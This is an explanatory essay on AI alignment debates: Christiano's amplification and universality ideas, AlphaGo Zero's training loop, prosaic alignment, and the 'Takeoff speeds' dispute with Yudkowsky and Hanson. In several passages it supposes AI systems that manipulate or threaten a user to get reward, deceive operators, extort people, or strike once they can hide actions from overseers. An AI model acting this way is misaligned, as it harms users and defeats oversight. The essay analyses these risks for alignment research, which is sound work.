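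This leaves an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. The pieces have to be simple enough to be safe but rich enough for the group to remain universal, and nobody has shown that any pieces are both. To estimate roughly what would be safe, Christiano measured a question's complexity as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person choosing questions at random, by some mixture of sensible methods, would choose Q. Ten people could test about two million such questions a year, and more if they searched deliberately for attacks. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He had no similar estimate of how many kinds of question universality requires, and thought that finding a small sufficient set would take a better understanding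 of intelligence.

He later tried to define universality more exactly, in *Towards formalizing universality*. The new definition compares a question-answering system with any computation slightly simpler than itself, from the point of view of an outside judge. If 𝔼¹ stands for the system's expectations, 𝔼² for the simpler computation's and 𝔼 for the judge's, the system dominates the computation when

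𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. Put simply, a judge who hears both opinions always goes with the system's. If the system forecasts 3 degrees tomorrow and the computation forecasts 8, the judge expects 3. An overseer with this property should be hard to trick, because the judge doesn't expect the learner to know anything useful that the overseer has missed.

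Christiano didn't think HCH would meet this standard if the people in it could receive unrestricted inputs, since strange enough inputs would make them behave badly. But restricting the inputs also removes some of their knowledge, so a judge who has that knowledge will no longer always defer to the system. He called this problem subtle but thought it could probably be resolved. Until someone resolves it, starting from a human is a plausible way past the threshold, but there is no proof that it works for the restricted human the scheme would use.

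### How AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose training had much the same structure. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described how the program learned the game from its rules alone, without studying any human games.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a board position s, the network produces a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. The program plays random moves at first. Before each move it also runs a tree search, which tries 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds. The search favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and gives a bonus to moves that have a high probability in p but that it has rarely tried. It then produces new move probabilities, π, which are highest for the moves it tried most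 often. Moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than moves chosen using p.

The program plays whole games against itself in this way and records the winner, z. It then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second pulls the network's immediate move probabilities towards those produced by the slower search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, making them stronger.

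The first run took about three days and included 4.9 million games and 700,000 updates to the network. After 3 hours the program greedily captured stones, as a human beginner would. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of influence and territory. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had taken months to train and had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. At 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and compared it with the earlier programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

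| Program | Known for | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day version | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero network, without search | picks its first-choice move | 3,055 |

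Search adds 2,130 points, the difference between the last two rows. The network alone has learned enough to play nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which did use search and ran on 176 graphics processors. Training clearly loses a lot of what the search finds, but repeating the loop still improves play because each new search starts from a better network.

### Three readings of the same program

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Hanson all published readings of AlphaGo Zero within days, and MIRI (2017) listed the three together in its November newsletter.

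In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) called the program a proof of concept for his alignment strategy. The network is the weak policy A, the tree search is the amplification, and training the network to predict the search's choices is the distillation. As the network improves, the search improves too, and the network "chases this moving target". Christiano stressed that the program repeatedly applies a procedure that improves its policy, rather than simply maximising a reward, and settles where the procedure can improve the policy no further. If researchers could find a procedure that made a policy more capable while keeping it aligned, they could use it in the same loop. Tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal wouldn't qualify, but Christiano thought that letting a well-intentioned policy think for longer might.

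The analogy is weakest when it comes to outside feedback. A commenter observed that every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if the moves are random, so the program always gets some information from outside its own judgments. A system that answers questions by consulting itself has no such outside check. A respondent conceded that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. The program is therefore good evidence that amplification and distillation can together raise ability, but it is no evidence that they preserve good intentions, because it did not test this.

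Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, also described the training as capability amplification in Christiano's style, but his conclusion was about takeoff. He now argued that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He recalled Hanson's view that knowledge accumulated piece by piece matters more than an AI's basic design, and that no single team would get far ahead of everyone else. Yet DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got a stronger player from a simpler design. In two years, computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond any human. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and admitted he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

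Silver and colleagues' measurements support him on the importance of design. They trained four networks on the same set of games. Switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about another 600.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that progress could be fast in a narrow domain. For him, the issue was still whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as broad as the economy. He argued that computer scientists already had simple tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real problems take complicated combinations of such tools, in which the mass of detail matters more than the overall design, so he thought finding another simple tool was little evidence either way. Some readers thought he was treating weak evidence as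 no evidence, because this tool had replaced many of the hand-built parts in earlier Go programs.

Hanson was right that a board game couldn't settle a dispute about the whole economy. But he also estimated from past progress that human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long. Language models have also weakened his argument about complexity, because one general design now handles a very wide range of work. They are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's other claim, that a single team will leave everyone else behind, because several competing companies have them.

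### A fast rise made of small steps

AlphaGo Zero is a real counterpart to the hypothetical chess program that trains over a weekend. Silver and colleagues reported that its learning "progressed smoothly", but it made nearly 10,000 small updates an hour, which took it from random moves to superhuman play in three days.

Progress looks less abrupt in the public record than in AlphaGo Zero's training run. By the time AlphaGo Zero appeared, people had watched three weaker versions beat professionals over two years. The 40-day version was 327 Elo points above AlphaGo Master, a smaller gap than those between the earlier versions, though the programs ran on different hardware. AlphaGo Zero covered a huge range of ability in training, but people had already seen programs play at most of those levels. But all four programs came from DeepMind, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of one laboratory ahead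 of the others.

A better design can also still be trained in small steps. Even with its improved network, AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and passed through beginner and intermediate stages. With ALBA's throttle, a laboratory could supervise similarly gradual training even after a sudden breakthrough. Repeating amplification and distillation therefore doesn't depend, explicitly or implicitly, on gradual progress in the world. Christiano's hope for AlphaGo Zero's approach depended on future systems using similar methods. He wrote that the approach might get people much of the way to aligned AI if powerful systems happened to look like that program.

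The loop's speed depends largely on how long each amplification takes. For AlphaGo Zero it took less than half a second per move. A person spending one day on each of its 4.9 million training games would have needed more than 13,000 years. Amplification with people is practical only if the learner can generalise from a small number of human judgements, or if trained systems take over most of the human's part. Christiano later said that the iteration should run in parallel with ordinary machine learning training and take exactly as long. If so, the scheme could make capabilities rise as fast as AlphaGo Zero's did. DeepMind could leave its program running for three days because the rules of Go determined the winner of every game, but a developer who did the same with iterated amplification would be relying on overseers that the loop itself had produced.

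## "Prosaic AI alignment" and the demand for secure, competitive and scalable methods, 2016 to 2017

ALBA and amplification are methods for training a learning system, so they are useful only if powerful AI comes from learning systems that resemble today's. In November 2016 Christiano argued that this was likely enough to be the largest focus of alignment research. He called such AI "prosaic AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly what people can do) built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works.

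### Why not wait for the AI?

Christiano thought that if powerful AI turned out to be prosaic, it would be a mistake to put off work on alignment until it existed. Its builders would learn which known technique works, fill in many details of how to train it, and have a real system to experiment on. He guessed that this might make alignment researchers several times more efficient. But they would learn nothing fundamentally new about intelligence, so they would have little reason to expect a fundamentally new idea about alignment, and would probably still lack a plan if they didn't already have one.

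In 2016, Christiano could imagine writing a program that might become superhuman if somebody ran it with enough computing power and adjusted the settings. But nobody knew what code to write for alignment, or even which experiments to run.

Christiano expected developers to push prosaic AGI past human level with reinforcement learning, and illustrated the danger with a business that runs entirely as software and learns to maximise its profit. It might make cheaper widgets than any human company, but it might also manipulate people, extort money and influence government policy. The public probably benefits as long as the law can restrain the business and its shareholders control its rewards, but nobody has a ready way to make it serve their interests once it is more powerful than its owners and the police.

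A reader later objected that rewards shape how a system thinks but don't necessarily make it want reward. Christiano agreed that a trained system need not be trying to get reward, but argued that nobody knew which rewards would produce a system that carries out human wishes.

Researchers also didn't know which details of the eventual AI would matter, but Christiano gave an upper limit on how much this could slow their work. Suppose there are several possible designs, each needs a completely different alignment method, and the most likely design has a 25% chance of being built. Researchers who work on that design have a 25% chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design.

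### The forecasts, ten years later

Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. If prosaic AGI was possible, he thought there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years (by 2026 to 2036). He also guessed, based on diminishing returns, that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later.

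The first figure, "more than 10%", now looks very cautious. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of data and then improve with reinforcement learning. The Transformer appeared the year after Christiano wrote, but he counted new architectures among the details. A reader who took his figure to mean "probably not" would have prepared for the wrong future, although events haven't contradicted the figure itself, because it is only a lower bound.

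The time range has held up better. It began in November 2026, and by then Christiano took seriously the possibility of superintelligence within a year.

The label has also lasted. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, Scott Alexander called prosaic alignment the most popular paradigm in the field.

### A familiar method can arrive suddenly

Christiano's argument assumes continuity between current methods and those used to build AGI. He never claimed that weaker systems would be in wide use before AGI, and even considered what would happen if people found themselves with prosaic AGI "tomorrow".

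They would have to keep the most powerful systems out of use, or limit them enough to stay in control of them, until researchers had found and tested an alignment method. Anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might quickly overtake the honest majority. Christiano thought people would probably manage this, but with an unreasonably high chance of disaster.

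He called this situation especially risky if AI progress was surprisingly rapid. He also worried about a tense political climate, fragmented AI development and a large "hardware overhang", meaning that enough computing power already exists to run a new algorithm at enormous scale as soon as somebody finds it. An overhang could let a prosaic system appear with little warning.

The case for starting early therefore does not depend, explicitly or implicitly, on gradual progress in the world. If anything, a fast takeoff strengthens it, because people would have less time to do the research while maintaining a fragile agreement.

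Christiano (2016), in *Handling destructive technology*, accepted that even a successful alignment method would only delay the need for global coordination, since AI might be followed by other inventions that are catastrophic unless everybody holds back. He still thought alignment work was worth doing, and used a small model to defend this view in a discussion with Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals.

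Let P₁ be the probability that people learn to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and P₂ the probability that they do so before the next dangerous invention after it. If AI is the last such invention, solving alignment raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 − P₁. If another follows, the increase is only P₂ − P₁. For example, if P₁ is 0.2 and P₂ is 0.7, the benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Christiano claimed that the benefit would fall by no more than half, meaning that people who had failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of doing so before the next dangerous invention. Dai thought that estimate was far too high. His doubt is more serious if takeoff is fast, because AI that speeds up all of technology could also bring the next dangerous invention sooner.

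### Three demands on an alignment method

In February 2017 Christiano wrote that alignment researchers should make learning systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, find ways of turning human judgement into rewards, and develop amplification for tasks on which human judgement isn't good enough. His example of such a task was city planning. People can train a system to write plans that sound good to them, but they might have to spend billions of dollars trying plans out to train one directly on how well its plans work.

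He then set three demands that he thought most research programmes would fail to meet.

A **secure** method works even when circumstances are as unfavorable as an adversary could make them. Christiano didn't expect any AI to perform well on every input, but he hoped it would never respond to a bad one by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they kept physical control of the hardware and the training process. A secure delivery robot might stop moving when someone gives it nonsensical instructions, but it wouldn't try to harm its owner.

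Christiano wanted alignment methods to be secure partly because the world contains real attackers. Insecure software is tolerable when it handles small sums under close supervision, but much less so when it enforces the law. Another reason was that there might not be time for trial and error. Engineers usually make things safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing them, which works because technology changes slowly compared with human planning. But Christiano thought it "quite likely" that powerful AI would arrive during or after a period of acceleration. He therefore wanted arguments for why a method works as well as successful trials, an approach he later took much further at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

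A **competitive** method produces aligned systems as capable and efficient as the best anyone could build by any means. In Christiano's stricter version, if a system uses n units of resources in total and a(n) of them go to alignment, the share a(n)/n should approach zero as AI improves. For example, if a(n) is the square root of n, a system that uses 100 units devotes 10 to alignment, or 10%, and one that uses 10,000 devotes 100, or 1%.

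Alignment methods need to be competitive mainly because developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, so nobody can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone. Laws might stop developers from skimping within one country, but a country that handicapped its own AI industry could fall behind a less careful rival.

A **scalable** method works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. In an earlier post, Christiano gave examples of methods that don't scale. A party-planning AI that earns reward whenever its user presses a button works well at first. Once it plans parties better than the user does, it has the same problem as the chess program graded by a weak player, and it may also find ways to manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button. A car that imitates a human driver will copy the human delay of a few hundred milliseconds before braking, however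 good its learning algorithm becomes, so cars trained in other ways will outperform it.

If a method doesn't scale, researchers have to keep repairing it as AI improves. The repairs take money and time, which eventually makes the method uncompetitive as well. Christiano would have accepted such a method if repairing it took little money and time compared with improving AI, but he didn't trust anyone to predict that it would.

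All three demands come from much the same distrust of prediction. When the future is unclear, it is easy to decide that a method will probably be secure, competitive or scalable enough. Christiano thought that holding to the strict standard would make it harder for researchers to fool themselves.

One reader worried that the strict standard could waste years. Researchers might never find a way to guarantee that a system is robust, or prove that there isn't one, while the systems people actually train turn out to be robust enough. Christiano defended the standard by saying that he saw no fundamental obstruction yet, and that finding one would tell people what to prepare for. This doesn't fully answer the worry that researchers might find neither a solution nor an obstruction.

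### Does competitiveness assume a gradual takeoff?

Christiano's main reason for wanting competitive methods depends on less careful rivals being close enough to catch up. If one laboratory were three years ahead and its safe method doubled the length of every project, a one-year project would take two years, and the laboratory would still be well ahead when it finished. It would need a competitive method much less than a laboratory with a lead of a few weeks would.

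This reason requires close rivals, whatever the speed of progress. It seems to depend implicitly on gradual progress because, when slightly weaker systems are already in use, a rival usually has one. But two laboratories a month apart in a fast takeoff would also be under extreme pressure to cut corners. A gradual takeoff could also have a single leader, and Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, allowed for continuous acceleration within one large firm. In 2016 he had listed fragmented development and surprisingly rapid progress as separate dangers.

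People who expected one project to pull ahead had different plans. Dai observed that Christiano was only trying to match unaligned AI, while MIRI wanted to beat it to prevent it from undergoing an intelligence explosion. According to Jessica Taylor, Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, hoped that a safety-minded project would gain a large first-mover advantage, perhaps through a fast takeoff of its own. Even so, Soares worried about alignment methods that drastically reduced efficiency. A long lead lets a developer tolerate only a limited loss of efficiency.

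Christiano had a second reason for wanting alignment methods to be competitive, which applies however fast AI progresses and however many rivals a developer has. Developers can easily tell that a method is uncompetitive if, for example, it rules out a powerful technique, but it is very hard for them to estimate how much they will lose by following it. He also thought that a method that works with every technique people can foresee is more likely to work with the ones they can't.

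Christiano also saw value in methods that fell slightly short of matching unaligned AI. In slides from January 2017, he wrote that if researchers couldn't fully match it, the world would face a legal and political problem whose difficulty would depend on how close they had come. A 5% overhead is easier to impose by treaty than a 500% one.

### Scalability as insurance against speed

Christiano explicitly gave fast progress as a reason for wanting scalability. He wrote that if AI research becomes largely automated, AI capabilities may change rapidly, and people will want alignment methods that keep working as they change. A team that needs six months to repair its method after each big advance can keep up if advances come every two years, but not if they come every two months.

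Christiano's case for scalability did not depend on a gradual takeoff, since gradual progress would make scalability less urgent. The same is true of security, which he wanted partly because accelerating progress might rule out learning from mistakes. His reasons for wanting both are consistent with his expectation of a gradual takeoff, because he expected even a gradual takeoff to be very fast by ordinary standards.

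In the earlier post, Christiano guessed that things would turn out fine even if people did nothing special about alignment, so his demand for scalability should not be read as a forecast. He imagined worse trajectories, as a car designer imagines crashes, to find out where safety work was needed. He even assumed that nobody would get any better at designing rewards, which he considered implausible, because the assumption exposed the problem he wanted to study.

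Scalability does depend on future AI systems using methods similar to existing ones. Christiano said the word is meaningful only relative to a particular kind of progress, and he began with kinds that are easy to foresee, such as faster computers, better optimisation and richer models. An alignment method could keep working after a thousandfold increase in computing power in a single afternoon and still fail when somebody invents an entirely different kind of algorithm. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, he recommended getting scalable methods to work on contemporary systems first, then moving to more pessimistic assumptions as the easier versions succeeded. Researchers could begin with the systems they had in 2016, without relying on slightly better ones arriving later.

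### MIRI's doubt that anyone can align such systems

Christiano acknowledged that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed people needed a much deeper understanding of intelligence before building AGI, and would be in serious trouble otherwise.

Taylor wrote an account of the dispute and checked MIRI's side with Soares. She found that both sides believed that a very intelligent system could have worthless goals, that it would by default seek resources and deceive its operators, and that patching one failure would usually leave the underlying problem in place.

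They disagreed about what it takes to trust a system. MIRI wanted to know why an AI reasons as it does. For example, in minimax, a classic method for playing games such as chess, the program assumes that each player will choose their best move and works backwards from the possible outcomes. A person can follow every step and would recognise the reasoning as an idealised version of their own. A neural network that predicts which mathematical statements are true may be very accurate, but it doesn't explain how anyone should reason about a statement they can't yet prove. Training the network leaves that question unanswered. MIRI's side argued that if the same is true of intelligence as a whole, researchers have no good account of why the system would be aligned.

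Christiano thought good reasoning might be as messy as biology, so the clean theory that MIRI wanted might not exist. Taylor counted the success of deep learning as evidence for this, since it suggests that AI usually gets good rules of reasoning by learning them. From his experience of technical research, Christiano also believed that nearly every problem either has a tractable solution or is impossible for a reason somebody can find. He therefore proposed taking whatever techniques make AI powerful and trying to build an aligned version of each, until a clear obstruction appeared.

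Taylor thought the hardest case was a task whose results take at least about two weeks of work to score. People can reason well about things that are hard to check. Astronomers, for example, draw conclusions about galaxies they will never visit, using rules they learned much closer to home. A developer could search for a program that does well on many quick tasks and hope that it has learned similar rules. But the program might use those rules to pursue its own goals. Christiano mostly agreed, and favoured MIRI's kind of theoretical work for this part of the problem.

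Christiano responded to the broader charge of infeasibility by arguing that "nobody can solve this" is a claim about every method anyone might ever invent. Such claims are very hard to establish, and he thought the arguments for this one were nowhere near rigorous enough. If MIRI was right anyway, he wanted to know why, because developers then couldn't expect to catch up on alignment after building AGI. The world would have to rely on coordination, and AI researchers probably wouldn't change course without strong evidence.

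Taylor noticed that Christiano had also taken on a sweeping claim, that every kind of unaligned AI system could be turned into a competitive aligned one. She wrote that finding one good system is far easier, and that if his approach failed, she expected this to be the reason. Christiano said that he wanted a recipe for each particular line of AI research and expected some lines to have none. He suggested one candidate, a system that builds a model of how a person judges translations, then searches for the translation the model rates highest. He could not yet see how to align such a system without losing efficiency, and said it might prove that his most ambitious goal was impossible.

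Dai didn't expect a clean proof either way. He thought aligned systems would cost more to design, maintain and protect, for many messy reasons. Christiano replied that the extra cost could plausibly be 1,000% or 0.1%, and guessed it was closer to the low end. Taylor predicted that if Dai was right, researchers would know within ten years, because they would have tried to align many algorithms and kept ending up with weaker versions.

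The two sides never settled the matter. In 2019, the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* still described many of his disagreements with MIRI as messy and imprecise. MIRI did consider present methods, though. While a research fellow there, Hubinger (2020) compared schemes for the current machine learning paradigm, including iterated amplification, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

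The claim that present methods can produce AGI is easy to confuse with the claim that people can align what those methods produce. A member of MIRI's staff later explained that MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda took the first claim seriously without assuming the second. Progress since then has strongly supported the first claim, but this doesn't refute MIRI, which warned about people building AGI before they understand it.

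## The 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds"

On 24 February 2018 Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" on his blog, The Sideways View. He wrote it partly to draw out the case for a fast takeoff, which he felt he didn't understand because the people who expected one seemed to have wildly different reasons. He thought the two sides mostly disagreed about what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI. He pictured that AI arriving in a world that weaker AI had already radically changed, while his opponents pictured a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

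The most detailed reply came in September 2021, when Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in an online chat and then argued about it with Christiano. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is bad-tempered in places, but it is the best record of where they disagree.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires steady growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, a rate at which it doubles in about 23 years.

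One reader at first thought the criterion was true by definition, because anything that doubles in one year has also doubled over the four years ending at the same moment. The word "complete" rules this out because it means the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts.

| Year | Output in a slow takeoff | Output in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 119 | 103 |
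| 2 | 141 | 106 |
| 3 | 168 | 109 |
| 4 | 200 | 113 |
| 5 | 400 | 226 |

Christiano described a fast takeoff as annual growth going from 3% to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. At 3,000%, output doubles about every ten weeks. Yudkowsky objected that this wasn't his view. He expected growth to stay near 5% until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so economists would never record 3,000% growth. He was still willing to argue for a fast takeoff by Christiano's criterion if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling.

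The word "slow" has caused disagreement ever since. Christiano wrote that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because weaker AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so on their view AI's large effects come sooner relative to superintelligence but later relative to today. The LessWrong user Raemon complained in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that policymakers would hear "slow" and assume they had plenty of time, when a smooth takeoff might finish earlier because people would be using AI to improve AI throughout. Raemon preferred the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

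Christiano had meant to set the threshold for a fast takeoff beyond anything in history. But AI Impacts found, in one set of estimates of past world output, two periods around the agricultural revolution in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong, though he was sceptical of the numbers. A fast takeoff by his criterion would therefore be a much quicker version of something that may have happened before.

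### Why a slightly worse AI should come first

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone works out how to build an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse one. This AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Because it would be so valuable, people will pay to build it as soon as they can.

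Suppose a company can raise $20 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise $10 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of absurd profits. He thought this kind of argument had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

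Yudkowsky agreed that precursors always exist but denied that they have to matter. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also pointed out that an AI has a reason to behave well while it can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators, but a reason to strike once it can hide all of them. A small improvement in its ability to hide its actions could thus suddenly change its behaviour.

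The Bitcoin example doesn't address Christiano's claim, which was about a technology's performance rather than its ingredients. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, it emerged that he had no strong view on whether an earlier system would contain 90% of the final technology. He argued that if some AI can explode in capability within a day, then years earlier there was one that could do it in a month, and that one would have exploded first. The nuclear pile is a better counterexample because its performance did jump. The point about concealment is better still, since it applies even if every ability improves smoothly.

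The argument also depends on investors recognizing which projects are promising. Yudkowsky compared the Wright brothers' spending with all the money people were putting into travelling machines at the time. A field can attract a lot of money while almost none of it goes to the important prototype. He thought Christiano was describing a world with unusually competent investors, one that would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19. Christiano replied that AI would attract trillions of dollars, leaving few cheap improvements for outsiders to find. He added that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

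So far the most capable systems have come from the most heavily funded line of research, with several companies close together at the front, which fits Christiano's picture. But he has also trusted too much in competition. In the same discussion he predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, because rivals would erode its enormous markup. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world in June 2024. A leader can evidently keep a large advantage even when everyone can see how much money there is to make in its industry.

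### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff came from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If AI develops in the same way, a nearly human-level system might be about as useful as a chimpanzee, and the next version might take over the world.

He answered that evolution selects for individual survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. An individual gains little by passing knowledge on to the next generation, however much the group gains. Evolution also can't improve a chimpanzee's capacity for science because science would be useful later. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so they should find such changes early.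 Christiano guessed that the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be nothing like the animal, and could have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018.

A reader raised the harder case of John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as anyone else's but who was far better at mathematics and technology than the average person. Christiano thought his argument still applied, but more weakly, because evolution comes closer to selecting humans for technical skill. He compared von Neumann's advantage to being four standard deviations faster than the average half-marathon runner, which he equated with making a car 50% faster. Improvements of that size in the land speed record had come about eight years apart. If information technology improves ten times as fast as cars, the step from an ordinary person to von Neumann would take less than a year. Christiano admitted that these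 figures seemed to undermine his point and that the analogy wasn't very good.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the comparison with chimpanzees. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet it got from something like a chimpanzee to a species that can master metallurgy, nuclear physics and spaceflight. So, he argued, some small changes to a mind must bring many abilities at once. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for all of these fields. People developing AI may be looking for something different from what evolution selected for, but they are searching among possible minds that include ones like ours.

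Richard Ngo examined both halves of Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will keep finding all the simple, powerful changes to AI. He doubted the first partly because culture may be nearly useless until animals can copy one another accurately. If each copy of a skill succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts ten steps on average, and at 95% it lasts twenty. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable, and AI might have similar thresholds.

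Ngo's doubts about the developers are more damaging to Christiano's argument. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea for a decade, it may have a much bigger effect when somebody tries it, because computing power has grown. Developers also can't always select for usefulness, so they train on what they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that other skills follow. This is closer to what evolution did than Christiano allowed.

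Christiano's answer gives a good reason not to assume that AI will repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans, but it does not show that AI will avoid such a jump. He needs the basic argument to show that. Yudkowsky was right that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default in the essay and then considers whether each objection is strong enough to overturn it.

### A missing insight

Christiano also doubted that a single discovery would turn weak AI into powerful AI. He thought technology didn't usually work that way, and that AI had depended less on key insights than many fields had. He asked his opponents for their best historical examples of a technology advancing that way.

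In the essay's comment thread, one reader suggested that an algorithmic breakthrough could start a fast takeoff by removing the last obstacle to self-improving AI, especially if enough computers already existed. The reader had in mind problems that people solve with a method whose running time grows needlessly fast with the size of the problem, until somebody finds a fundamentally better one. Christiano asked for cases in which such an advance had made typical problems about 100 times faster to solve and had mattered economically. He said that even one case would change his view a little, and that many would change it a lot.

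The reader could offer only a niche result from unpublished research, and explained that large jumps were most common on problems few people cared about, since popular problems have usually had their giant improvements already. This supports Christiano's prediction that heavy investment would use up the easy gains, though the support is weaker if the decisive problem is one that nobody yet knows is important.

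Yudkowsky's list in 2021 included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and the Transformer. Christiano thought AlphaGo's sharp rise came from a large laboratory entering a field in which individual programmers had set the pace. That can happen only once per field, and it has already happened in AI as a whole. His account is plausible, but he admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. He expected the Transformer to show no great jump on a graph of performance against model size, though he had only one such graph in mind. He said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for or how many people had been working on the problem. Neither man presented measurements that would have settled any of these cases.

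### Universality

A fast takeoff might also begin at the universality threshold from Christiano's writing on amplification. Above this threshold, copies of a reasoner can together become arbitrarily smart. AI is below it today and will one day cross it, so its abilities might increase suddenly at that point.

Christiano thought this wrongly pictured AI as a handicapped human whose handicap gradually shrinks to nothing. He argued that if universality is very useful, developers will accept slower, more expensive AI with weaker abilities elsewhere to get it early. The first universal AI will then perform poorly, and it will cross the threshold well before it can transform the world. He suspected that people could already have built universal AI in 2018 but hadn't bothered because it would have performed badly.

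Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first universal AI would have a simpler mind than a chimpanzee's, but he denied that years would have to pass before it became dangerous. When early humans became general thinkers, they couldn't write computer code, do precise arithmetic or master Go in a day. A universal AI might have all those skills from the start. Its owners could also give it a hundred times more computing power as soon as it showed promise, which nobody could do for an early human.

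He was right about this gap in the argument. Suppose the first universal AI does work worth 1% of a person's, and its owners increase its computing power a hundredfold over the following year. If its value rises in proportion, it matches a person by the end of that year. Christiano could therefore be right that universality comes early and still be wrong about the four-year doubling. His forecast also needs a claim about how fast a poor universal system improves, and the essay supports that claim mainly with a general expectation of smooth progress.

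### Self-improvement

Christiano accepted that AI improving AI could produce runaway growth. He argued only that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. In 2021 he said he expected AI at some point to double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then perhaps double it again six months later and again three months after that. Doublings that take twelve months, six, three and so on would all fit into two years, so even this gradual takeoff would be explosive.

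Yudkowsky replied, "Oh, come on," and gave the example of a nuclear pile, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and has a factor of 0.999, there will probably be none left after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, there will be about 22 million. He said a mediocre self-improver might come a month before a great one, or an hour before.

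Christiano responded that AI should overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. If human research takes a year to double the ability of AI, an AI that can do the same work in a year is already as important as all the human researchers. He asked why nobody would notice AI's contribution until it could double its ability in ten seconds.

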